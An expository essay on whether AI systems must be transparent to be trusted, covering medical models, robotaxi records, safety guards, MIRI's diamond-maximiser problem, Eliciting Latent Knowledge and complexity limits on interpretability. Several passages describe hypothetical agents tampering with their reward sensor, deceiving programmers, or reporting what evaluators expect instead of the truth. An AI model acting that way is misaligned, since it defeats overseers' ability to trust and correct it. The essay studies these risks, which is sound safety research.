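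A related argument is that people who ask for an interpretable system usually want something else, such as fewer errors, less discrimination, or someone to hold responsible. If they can get these by testing the system on varied data or auditing its decisions, they don't need to understand its workings. Since researchers disagree about what "interpretable" means, a rule requiring interpretability might not produce any of these benefits.

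A well-known case from medicine supports both sides. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues reported on a neural network that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Doctors at the hospitals that supplied the data usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. If a hospital had used the scores to decide who could go without intensive care, some asthmatics might have died as a result. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and change the weight given to asthma.

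A defender of opaque systems can reply that the network correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to predict who would die without that care. This is true, but the mistake is much easier to notice once somebody has seen how asthma affects the network's predictions. Tests on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger, because the asthmatics in those records had also received intensive care.

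The comparison with drugs also has limits. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the drug, so any large difference between the groups is probably due to the drug. The result remains useful because next year's tablets will contain the same molecule and human bodies will work in much the same way. A driverless car, by contrast, may get new software next month and drive in a new city the month after. Even with drugs, the patients in a clinic are often older or sicker than those in the trial, and doctors have to guess how much difference this makes. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical machine learning is a problem where it threatens either the system's ability to work in new settings or good joint decisions by doctors and machines.

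Unlike a tablet, a language model may recognise a trial and behave differently in it. Trials also establish only moderate reliability. A drug that seriously harms one patient in 10,000 can be worth prescribing, but an aircraft control system that failed that often would be unacceptable. So the medical argument works best for a system that stays the same, handles cases like those in its trials, and doesn't have to be extremely reliable.

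### Are people any more transparent?

Hospitals, courts and employers rely on human judgement although nobody can inspect the brain that produces it. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human beings are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs their argument with the premises that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers and that, if they are, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken.

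Psychologists have found plenty of evidence that people are opaque, even to themselves. In an experiment by Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people demand more explanation from algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide, as Young (2022) reported for the British Psychological Society.

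Zerilli and colleagues therefore recommend that machines explain themselves as people do, in terms of reasons and goals. A loan officer who rejects an application might mention the applicant's debts, but would not describe her own neurons. Some software already gives similar-looking explanations. A tool called LIME varies the inputs to an opaque model, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. For a medical system, it might list sneezing and a headache as the symptoms that pointed to flu.

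Peters (2022) argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that this overlooks how giving a reason can influence a person's later decisions. Suppose the loan officer says that she refuses applicants with large debts. Even if she made this up afterwards, she now has a motive to refuse the next heavily indebted applicant too, since otherwise she would look inconsistent or dishonest. Her explanation may become accurate because she gave it. LIME's explanation has no such effect on the model it describes. Peters claims only that this sometimes makes people more transparent than machines, which is enough to show that the two are not always equally opaque. He also cites Maclure's point that courts, professional norms and other institutions check human decisions and compensate for some of the failings of individuals.

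Hill accepts that people may be just as opaque as machines but rejects the other premise. Human brains are all fairly alike and change very slowly, and people have had a long time to learn what to expect from them. AI systems differ widely from one another and change quickly. Someone who cannot explain a colleague's hunches can still be sure that the colleague will not do certain bizarre things, while an opaque machine might carry out its instructions in a way no person would consider. Hill's example, taken from writers who worry about extreme risks from AI, is a machine that turns the universe into paper clips. He makes the same point about discrimination. Society knows a good deal about how people discriminate, but an algorithm may find new ways to discriminate and to hide it.

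This is a good reply to Zerilli and colleagues, but it also weakens the general claim that confidence requires transparency. Hill trusts human beings because of long experience of how they behave. He says there might be no relevant difference between people and a single kind of opaque AI that was as predictable and changed as slowly. On this view, a long and varied record could make up for a lack of understanding, though today's systems change too fast to build one.

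Much of this debate is about whether a person deserves an explanation of a decision, which is separate from whether the decision-maker is reliable. If judges are opaque, it doesn't follow that either judges or machines are right most of the time. And when a machine breaks down because of a technical detail, engineers can't work out which part to fix from an explanation in terms of its reasons and goals.

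### What a robotaxi's record could show

Researchers can compare robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, with human drivers by counting crashes per mile for each. They don't need to know anything about the software to do this.

A robotaxi fleet's driving record can show fairly quickly whether it has fewer injury crashes than human drivers would. Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet has driven 100 million miles and had 20 such crashes, where human drivers would have had 100. Luck couldn't plausibly explain such a large gap, but an unfair comparison might. The human figure has to come from similar streets, times of day and weather. If the robotaxis stay in the depot during snowstorms while people drive through them, the comparison will be biased against human drivers. It can also be biased against the robotaxis, for example if the operator reports every minor injury while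 police records leave them out.

Death rates take much longer to compare. At the American rate of about one death per 100 million miles, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 37% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death. Such a record is therefore only weak evidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers.

Researchers could estimate the risk of death from the number of injuries, but they would have to assume that the same share of crashes is fatal for robotaxis as for human drivers. For human drivers, that share reflects mistakes such as speeding or driving drunk. An opaque system could crash less often but in stranger and more dangerous ways. The Cruise car, for example, dragged a pedestrian along the road, which few human drivers would knowingly do. Crash counts also miss some kinds of harm. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that San Francisco reported dozens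 of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services. Any harm caused by delaying an ambulance would not appear in a robotaxi's crash record.

If a fair comparison showed far fewer injuries with the car than with human drivers, a passenger would still have good grounds for believing that the car is less likely than a human driver to injure her, on those streets and with that software. This would be true even if the designers could not explain how its networks recognise a cyclist. This is a counterexample to the confidence version of the claim, at least for moderate requirements. The counterexample is impure, though, because the injury record covers the whole car, which may include conventional safety checks that its designers understand very well.

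### Putting a guard around an opaque component

Bloomfield and Rushby would rely mainly on such checks for safety. Since they doubt that engineers can understand most learned components well enough to assure them, they try to design systems whose safety doesn't depend on those components. They add a guard, a simpler, separately assured component that checks the learned component's actions during operation and overrides unsafe ones. Engineers then don't have to show in advance that the learned component will always behave properly.

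The clearest example is a drone flown by AI that is safe as long as it stays within a certain region of airspace, known as a geofence. A conventional navigation system checks the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the drone gets too close to the boundary. The engineers need to know how the drone flies, but not why the AI chose its route. If the drone travels at 20 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 40 metres to stop. The guidance system must take over at least that far from the boundary, plus a margin for wind and its own reaction time. This calculation would stay the same if the AI were replaced with a different one, or with a random number generator.

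Nuclear power stations use several layers of control and protection. The operational control system runs the plant efficiently. A limitation system intervenes if the plant starts to leave its safe operating range. If that fails, a shutdown system shuts the plant down safely. Engineers build all three carefully, but only the shutdown system has to meet the plant's full safety requirement. The limitation system is still valuable because it reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. These systems all use conventional software, but Bloomfield and Rushby propose a similar arrangement for machines with learned components.

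Two components that are each only fairly reliable can achieve the same result together if they rarely fail on the same demands. If each fails on one demand in 10,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail together on only one in 100 million. But some situations are hard for any component, and if the same one in 10,000 defeats both, the second adds nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no feasible way to show that failures are independent, so they want at least one layer that engineers can assure by itself.

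The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, lacked such a layer, and bugs in its software gave patients overdoses. Durán lists poor testing, cryptic error messages and the lack of redundant safety mechanisms among the signs that it was unreliable. The software was conventional, so the case for a guard doesn't depend on machine learning.

### The Uber crash

A geofence guard needs only the drone's position, but a guard in a car needs the positions of other people, which are hard to determine without machine learning.

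On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the car's software kept changing its classification of what it had detected:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar |
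| 5.2 | Other | Lidar |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Lidar |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Lidar |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Lidar |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Lidar |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Lidar |

As a result, the part of the software that tracks moving objects never worked out where she was going.

Suppose the car had also had a guard designed to stop it from driving into anyone's path. If the guard relied on the car's world model, the internal representation the car uses to predict the effects of its actions, it would have checked each action against a model in which nobody was crossing the road. The guard would have let the car continue even if engineers had understood every line of the guard's code and proved it correct.

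The learned parts were only partly to blame. The car combined its sensors using a system of priorities that favored first one and then another. Such priorities are fairly easy to understand, but Bloomfield and Rushby call them a particularly poor method. Better methods have since replaced them, though nobody knows how to assure those either.

One remedy is to give the guard its own, simpler way of sensing the road, as automatic emergency braking does in many ordinary cars. A guard that brakes for any solid object ahead would not have to classify the object as a vehicle or a bicycle, so it might have done better in Arizona. But it would also brake for a cardboard box that the car could safely drive over, and hard braking in traffic is dangerous. Braking for objects ahead also doesn't cover every hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which emergency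 braking systems gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against sideways collisions at intersections.

Another remedy is to build two perception systems in different ways, in the hope that one will notice what the other misses. This helps most when both contribute to a single world model. If each has its own model and they disagree, the engineers have no obvious way to tell which is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the possible arrangements roughly as follows:

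| Arrangement | Can engineers assure its safety? |
|---|---|
| Learned perception and action, no guard | No |
| Guard that relies on the car's own world model | No, because the model may be wrong |
| Guard that relies on a model built by two different perception systems | Weakly |
| Conventional backup guard with its own simple sensing | Yes, if it covers the hazards and its interventions are acceptable |
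| The two previous arrangements together | Yes, with fewer interventions by the backup |

The last arrangement resembles the safety layers of a nuclear plant. The more sophisticated guard might change lanes early to avoid an obstacle, so that the crude one rarely has to brake hard. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest giving the car several backup guards for different conditions. In dense traffic, one guard might use radar and emergency braking, while on a motorway another might look further ahead with cameras and reduce the car's speed. The car then needs a component that recognises which conditions it is in, and engineers have to assure that component too. Bloomfield and Rushby think this recognition might be simple enough to do without AI, but they offer the idea as a direction for research.

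A guard also needs a safe action to fall back on. A drone can turn back, and operators can usually shut down a reactor, although Fukushima shows how complicated even that can be. A car in fast traffic may have no action that is safe for everyone. Sometimes it is better to change the system's task. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an autonomous shuttle bus could run on a dedicated track instead of sharing the road, so it would no longer need sophisticated perception.

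### Does a guard remove the need for transparency?

The geofenced drone shows that people can justifiably trust a system to be safe even if its designers don't understand every part of it. The designers don't need to understand the drone's AI at all, but they do need to understand the guard, the drone's flight and the hazards. For the most demanding uses, much of the demand for transparency therefore moves from the neural network to the guard's position check, which is far easier to understand.

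Engineers may not strictly need to understand even the guard. If it acts rarely and they can test it on realistic demands, testing alone might justify moderate confidence in it. But they still have to know what it should guard against. For example, if a geofence is in the wrong place because the map used to set it was wrong, tests based on the same map won't reveal the error.

Safety is also only part of reliability. The guard keeps the drone inside the fence, but it doesn't make the drone inspect the mine properly. A drone that has to be turned back from the boundary every few minutes is safe but useless for inspection. To trust the drone to do its job, people also need evidence about the learned component, from trials or from understanding how it works. The designers could see from the guard's log how often the drone had strayed, but not why the AI kept steering it towards the fence or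 how to stop it.

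## Must designers be able to read an agent's model of the world?

A guard works for the geofenced drone because engineers can list the hazards and the drone has a safe way to turn back. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, discuss agents that would plan better than people do, and think such agents could be very hard to restrict. An agent like this might get around a restriction in a way its designers never imagined, much as the evolved oscillator got around its lack of capacitors. Because a mistake could be catastrophic, Soares and Fallenstein want designers to have both test results and a formal understanding of why the system should work.

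Designers must understand exactly what problem they want the system to solve and why they should expect this particular system to solve it. Researchers can start on the first question now, but the second has to wait until somebody has a working design.

Soares and Fallenstein draw an analogy with the history of computer chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a chess move does not follow necessarily from the one before, as a step in a calculation does. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly. It would list every possible move, every reply to each, and so on to the end of the game, then work backwards to find the best first move. No computer can finish this search, but practical chess programs approximate it. A designer who knows Shannon's method can therefore explain why a shortcut such as looking a few moves ahead should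 work, without knowing why the program moved a particular bishop. Soares and Fallenstein want an equivalent method for an agent that acts in the real world, rather than a reading of every number in a network.

### An agent that makes diamonds

In a 2015 post for MIRI, Soares imagines a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and robotic factories, with the single goal of making as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms that are each covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The huge computer and simple goal remove the practical difficulties. Soares argues that if programmers still can't say how they would write the program, there is something about the problem they don't understand.

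They do know, in principle, how to write a program that maximises a score. The program treats every possible computer program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about its surroundings. It then works as follows:

1. Run each hypothesis and discard it if its output conflicts with what the sensors have recorded.
2. Give each remaining hypothesis h a weight w(h), with more weight for simpler ones.
3. For each possible plan, run the hypotheses to get the score R(h, plan) that each one predicts.
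4. Carry out the plan with the highest weighted total, Σ w(h) · R(h, plan).

The learner never looks inside a hypothesis. It doesn't have to, because the predicted score is part of the hypothesis's output.

Suppose the score is the reading on a scale that weighs finished diamonds. Under plan A, the factories make ten grams of diamond and the scale reads 10. Under plan B, a robot rewires the scale to read 1,000. A good hypothesis predicts both readings correctly, so the learner chooses B. Better predictions would only make it more certain that B scores higher. The method is sound if nothing can tamper with the scale, but a powerful agent in the real world could probably find a way. Soares and Fallenstein do not think that punishing the agent for tampering would solve the problem, because it would then have a reason to deceive its programmers until they could no longer stop it.

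To prefer plan A, the agent would have to maximise Σ w(h) · D(h, plan) instead, where D is the amount of diamond that would exist if h were true. However, a hypothesis does not output D. A hypothesis that predicts the scale's readings presumably represents the diamonds somewhere in its memory, but according to Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, there is no general rule for translating an arbitrary program's internal state into a statement about carbon atoms. Two programs could predict the same readings even if one stores a list of atoms and their positions and the other stores the strength of various fields at each point in space.

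MIRI concludes that the agent needs a world model whose contents it can search. The agent must find the carbon atoms and bonds in each predicted future, measure how much diamond they form, and choose the plan that leads to the most diamond. When Soares wrote, nobody knew how to program even the Jupiter-sized computer to build such a model.

In this argument, the agent's own program has to read the model. The designers are involved because they have to write the part of the program that counts diamond, and they can't do that without knowing how the model represents carbon. If the agent could learn to find the diamond by itself, its designers might not need to know this.

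### When the agent discovers new physics

Suppose the designers get a readable model made up of atoms, each labelled with its element. They write D to count atoms labelled "carbon" that have four bonds to other carbon atoms. The agent then discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and it builds a better model from these particles. Nothing in the new model has the label "carbon", so D is zero for every plan.

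The agent might keep acting instead of stopping. If it still gives a millionth of its weight to the old atomic model, only that model affects the total, so the agent would choose its plans as if the discredited physics were true.

The designers could prepare for this discovery with a better definition. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* counts any nucleus with six protons as carbon, however many neutrons it has. But protons consist of quarks, and a model written in terms of quarks need not have an entry for protons either. Each new definition requires someone who understands both the new physics and how the agent represents it. An agent better at physics than its designers could develop theories that none of them knew.

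Soares and Fallenstein call this the problem of ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things that a model treats as existing, and the problem is to find the goal's concepts in a world model with a different ontology. People do something like this all the time, as when someone learns some chemistry and still wants a diamond ring. MIRI suggests that people start with medium-sized things such as rocks, then add atoms and smaller particles underneath, without ever being sure they have reached the lowest level. Programmers would need a data structure that can add levels in this way and keep its links to the old concepts.

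*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that ontology identification is a family of problems that differ in difficulty and need different methods. The change from atoms to quarks is probably one of the simpler cases, because every carbon atom corresponds to some arrangement of smaller particles. An agent might instead predict events using concepts that don't correspond neatly to anything people think about.

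### Asking the model instead of reading it

Designers might hope to avoid reading the model by training it to answer questions. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine this idea in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with another diamond, which an AI has to protect from thieves. The AI controls the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery. A trained network called the predictor predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, which is the same problem as the rewired scale.

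To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a theft, the predictor has to take the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge, because the model uses it but its output doesn't reveal it. They consider adding a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on cases so simple that they are sure of the right answers, hoping that it would also answer correctly in harder cases.

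At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training perfectly. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator predicts what a person who saw the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

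| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it after clumsily covering the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows a flawless false picture | No | Yes |

Only the first three cases can appear in the training data, because the people who supply the answers would get the fourth wrong. If a case like the fourth were included anyway, the human simulator would copy their mistake and so score better than the translator.

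Christiano and colleagues tried to find a training method that would reliably produce the translator, and looked for a counterexample to each proposal. One proposal was to have a person plan the tampering and then supply the correct answers. Another was to have AI assistants teach people more about the world so they could judge harder cases. But a reporter could learn to simulate these better-informed people too, and would still give the wrong answer if the AI used, say, an undiscovered physical effect in transistors.

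They then looked for ways to favour the translator based on its internal workings, since its behaviour in training doesn't distinguish it from the human simulator. The simulator has to model how people reason, so it might seem more complex than the translator, and training could penalise complexity. However, translation may become more complicated as the predictor does, and eventually simulating a person could be simpler. Limiting computation seemed more promising, but they found no method that they could defend in every case. They were deliberately looking for worst cases, so their counterexamples show that a method could fail but are little evidence of how often it would.

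Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved part of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. In suitable conditions, a sufficiently capable agent's honest answers are all correct, which is a reason to try to train honesty by rewarding correct answers. But an evaluator can only reward answers that agree with its own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the highest possible reward is dishonest, because it gives the evaluator's answers instead of its own.

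Their main theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. For example, an agent might learn to judge whether code is correct from an engineer who labels every training example correctly but would miss subtle faults hidden on purpose. An agent that predicts whether code is correct and an agent that predicts what the engineer would say behave identically throughout training. A training method that selects agents only by their training performance may therefore produce either.

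The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonest agents are likely, and real training methods are biased, for instance towards some kinds of network. On the other hand, Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its designers describe the world with the same variables, so their result shows that designers would still have a problem even if they had solved ontology identification. As one remedy, they suggest that future work use interpretability methods to provide feedback during training, so that training no longer depends on behaviour alone.

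### Would different minds form the same concepts?

Translation would be easier if every good model of the world had to contain something that corresponds to diamond. John Wentworth has long argued that many concepts are natural abstractions, which very different minds would form because of how the world is structured. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a version of this for two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents.

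Alice's latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once she knows the latent, one part of the world tells her nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out the latent.

Temperature is their standard example. In a container of gas that has settled down, two well-separated regions have the same temperature, so Alice can find it by measuring either one. Once she knows it, learning the exact motions of the molecules in one region gives her practically no further information about those in the other.

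The theorem is that if Alice's latent is natural, and Bob's latent accounts for everything the two parts have in common, then anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can work out Alice's. Either part is enough to determine Alice's latent, so the two parts share this information. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must contain this information too.

The converse also holds. Bob could use a complete description of either part as his latent, because each includes everything the two parts share. If Alice wants a guarantee that works whatever Bob chooses, it must be possible to work out her latent from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

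The theorem still applies when its conditions hold only approximately, as they do in real cases. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000, and every possible bias is equally likely at first. Unless the coin is nearly fair, whichever side is more common in the first batch will be more common in the second. Seeing the second batch therefore leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave an average of at most about 0.12 bits.

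If "diamond" is a natural latent, a model that represents the world in terms of quarks could still contain it. For example, each half of a stone might be enough to show that the whole stone is diamond, and the stone's being diamond might account for nearly everything the two halves have in common. A model that explained the resemblance between the halves would then have to contain the information that the stone is diamond. But Wentworth and Lorell don't show that diamond, let alone a vaguer goal such as human flourishing, meets these conditions, and they point out that some parts of the world have no natural latent between them.

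Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the information is present. It doesn't establish where in the network the information is or how hard it will be to translate, and people would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. A reporter could also simulate a person instead of using the information.

Wentworth and Lorell mention, as evidence that concepts converge in practice, that babies learn new words from a handful of examples and that Huh and colleagues (2024) found signs that different modern networks form similar internal representations. These findings support the general idea of convergence but don't test whether the shared concepts meet the two conditions.

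### Do designers need this kind of theory?

Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, agrees with much of the argument. He led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a research funder. He thinks people should be very worried about an advanced AI unless they have a description of what it is doing that makes them confident in it, but he doubts that MIRI's research will provide one. He put the chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help at about 20% if researchers did little other safety work, and at about 10% given the alternatives.

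Dewey's main doubt was whether such a theory would apply to real systems. He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical theory of reasoning had helped anyone design or repair an AI system, even though the score-maximising learner with sealed hypotheses had been around for years. He also thought the first advanced systems might work in ways the theory didn't describe well, especially if they arrived soon and resembled the machine learning of the time. Later developments support him on this point. The most capable systems built since then are trained neural networks, which nobody derived from a theory of ideal agents.

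Soares replied in the comments that he didn't expect an advanced AI's code to be free of bugs or proven safe. He worried about small early mistakes that make a system very hard to correct later. For example, the designers of the C programming language chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this still causes security flaws. He also thought the score-maximising learner had been of little practical use because it mostly combined ideas the field already had, and that probability theory and Shannon's work were better examples of theory that engineers later relied on.

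Dewey preferred to train systems to reason in ways that people approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps, each of which people had endorsed. Even a rough grasp of human wishes would be enough for the system to guess that people don't want it to kill them. The proof by Friedl and colleagues is a problem for this proposal, because a system trained on approval may learn to produce steps that merely look good to the people who check them. Checking one step at a time should make this harder, but some steps may still depend on facts that people don't know.

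Part of the disagreement comes from the fact that supporters of MIRI's research have defended it in different ways. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, separate four arguments:

| Argument | What the research has to achieve | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful insights | It may advance AI's abilities more than its safety |
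| Deconfusion | Clearer ideas about agents and reasoning, even without an exact theory | Other research also clarifies these ideas, and inexact ones may not help with real systems |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one safe agent | Good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory, or the theory too costly to apply |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do | The same, though the goal is more ambitious |

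Dewey's doubts about real systems count most against the last two and less against deconfusion, which doesn't need an exact theory. The diamond example has arguably been useful for deconfusion already, since it helped people see the difference between maximising a score and achieving a goal, and Christiano and colleagues later studied a similar problem in trained networks.

Only the prediction argument would offer a way to understand opaque systems that other people have built. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who made this argument, but Wentworth told them that he was working towards a theory that would make this possible. Precise specification would instead let designers build a new system that they understood from the start. MIRI had a related aim when it later tried to build transparent systems.

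### Could an agent learn to value diamonds by itself?

Alex Turner, in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), argued that designers may not need to define diamond. He proposed starting with a network that has already formed a concept of diamond from its training data, then rewarding it for reaching diamonds in many situations. Training strengthens the computations that led to the reward. If those computations use the network's concept of diamond, the agent may come to choose plans because it expects them to lead to diamonds. The agent could then refine this concept as it learned more physics, as people do, without anyone rewriting a definition.

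Turner's proposal also suggests that the rewired scale may be less dangerous than it seems. The learner with sealed hypotheses seeks the highest score because its programmers wrote it to. A trained network doesn't necessarily seek reward, since reward is only what shaped it. It could correctly predict that rewiring the scale would give a higher reading and still not try to rewire it.

Critics reply that the agent may learn to value something else that went along with diamonds in training. Evolution favoured people who had more children, but people came to want sex, among other things, and invented contraception. An agent trained on diamonds might similarly come to want sparkling stones, and fill its warehouses with glass once glass was easier to make than diamonds. Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that if two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training, a training method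 with no preference between equally successful agents may produce an agent with either goal. More varied training rules out more of the wrong goals, but designers can only include variations they have thought of.

If Turner is right, designers could build an agent that makes diamonds without being able to read its model of the world. They would still have to find out whether it values diamonds or just sparkle, which they could settle by offering it glass. To detect wrong goals that nobody has thought to test for, they would need other evidence, such as finding the agent's concept of diamond inside the network and checking whether its choices depend on that concept.

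## What must be true of a system for anyone to be able to inspect it?

To learn whether an agent values diamonds or just sparkle, its designers might look for the concept of diamond inside its network. They may not find it even if they have all the weights. Some questions about programs can't be answered by any general method, and others can, but only by one that would take longer than the age of the universe. The answer may be too long for anyone to take in, or the evidence may fit several answers equally well. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved results about each of these obstacles, most of which limit computers as much as people.

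### Decidability: does a method exist?

A question about programs is decidable if some procedure finishes with the right answer for every program. In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no question about a program's behaviour is decidable unless the answer is the same for all programs. For example, no procedure can determine for every program whether it ever gives the command to accelerate. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether the code contains the word "if", which a simple search can answer.

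*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to AI. Suppose a verifier could read any program and correctly report whether all its outputs are acceptable. A programmer could then write a new program that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the new program's own code. The program would produce an unacceptable output if the verifier answered "acceptable", and only acceptable outputs if it answered "unacceptable". The verifier would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

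This result still allows many kinds of checking. An engineer can prove something about one particular program. A tool can return "unknown" for some programs, or reject some good ones as long as it never accepts a bad one. A tool can also work on a restricted class of programs that excludes the counterexample in the proof.

Most neural networks belong to such a class. The pole-balancing network with two layers of 256 units does the same fixed amount of arithmetic for every input and then stops. If each of its four inputs is a 32-bit number, there are 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and an engineer could in principle try them all to see whether the network ever outputs too large a force. The question is therefore decidable, but trying every input would take about 10²² years at a billion inputs a second.

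Real computers have limited memory, so strictly speaking Rice's theorem doesn't apply to them. Melo and colleagues reply that checking a computer exhaustively takes a much larger computer, which someone would then want to check as well.

Some designers would rather build systems whose properties follow from their construction. They start with a few components that they have proved to have a certain property, and a few ways of combining components that they have proved to preserve it. Anything they build from these also has the property. For example, a single layer of a network always finishes its calculation, and stacking one layer on another preserves this, so a network with any number of layers always finishes.

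Finishing is unusually easy to preserve when parts are combined. Nobody has a set of parts and ways of combining them that preserves "never drives into anyone's path", and two components that are safe separately can be dangerous together. For such properties, Melo and colleagues suggest a filter: a judge program that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. This filter is a kind of guard, and they concede that the main difficulty is defining the judge.

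A program with a loop may never finish. A language model writes a small piece of text at each step, and each step finishes, but the steps might never end, so developers cut the model off after a fixed number. An agent that calls the model repeatedly adds another loop, which needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues want every agent to end in one of about 32 final states, few enough for specialists to study one by one. They also suggest that 2⁸⁰ steps would be a tractable limit for checking, which seems optimistic, since a computer that took a billion steps a second would need 38 million years. They say that a system that always halts may still be misaligned, and that halting only makes it possible in principle to determine whether it is.

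Rice's theorem applies to readable code too. People can understand how a program works and still be unable to predict what it will do. For example, a short program could check each even number from four upwards and print a message if it reaches one that is not the sum of two primes. Anyone can follow every line, but nobody knows whether the program will ever print the message, because that depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unresolved since 1742.

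### Tractability: can anyone get the answer in time?

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows such a method for NP-hard problems, and in the worst cases the known methods can take about twice as long for each input added. A fast method for any of these problems would give fast methods for thousands of others that people have tried to solve for decades, so most computer scientists believe that none exists.

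Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used this theory to compare how hard different kinds of model are to explain. They imagine a journal that lets a machine reject papers, and an author who wants to know why. The author might ask three things:

- Smallest change: what is the least I could alter to get the paper accepted?
- Smallest sufficient reason: what is the shortest list of facts about the paper that guarantees rejection whatever the rest of it contains? The list might be that it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points.
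- Count: of all possible papers that share certain features with mine, how many would the machine accept?

They also considered the easier task of checking whether a given list of facts is sufficient. They compared decision trees, single-layer networks (which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold) and networks with several layers:

| Question | Decision tree | Single-layer network | Multilayer network |
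|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Tractable | Tractable | Hard |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Hard | Tractable | Harder still |
| Is this list of facts sufficient? | Tractable | Tractable | Hard |
| Count | Tractable | Hard, but easy to approximate | Hard even to approximate |

In a single-layer network, each input moves the total up or down by a fixed amount, so a program can find the smallest change that alters the output by flipping the most influential inputs first. In a multilayer network, the effect of one input can depend on the others, so this method may miss the smallest change. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, there are about 19 trillion ways to flip up to ten of them. Under a further assumption, Barceló and colleagues proved that the smallest change is harder to find in networks with 36 layers than in networks with six.

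These results largely support the common belief that trees and single-layer networks are easier to interpret than deep networks. A tree's smallest sufficient reason is still hard to find, though anyone can read off a longer one by following the tree's path to its answer. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure captures what people mean by interpretability, and they acknowledge that the ranking depends on which questions one asks about a model. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach from single decisions to a model's overall logic.

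Interpretability researchers usually ask which parts of a network produce a behaviour. They look for a circuit, a subset of units that gives the same output as the whole network when the other units are switched off. A small circuit would make a short explanation, but the 512 units in the pole-balancing network have about 10¹⁵⁴ subsets, so nobody can try them all.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding a circuit of limited size is NP-hard even if the circuit only has to match the network on a single input. The problem is harder still if the circuit has to match on every input. Neither using fewer layers nor accepting a circuit close to the smallest removes the difficulty. They think the gap in difficulty between the two problems partly explains why some published circuits match a network on the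 test data but not on other inputs.

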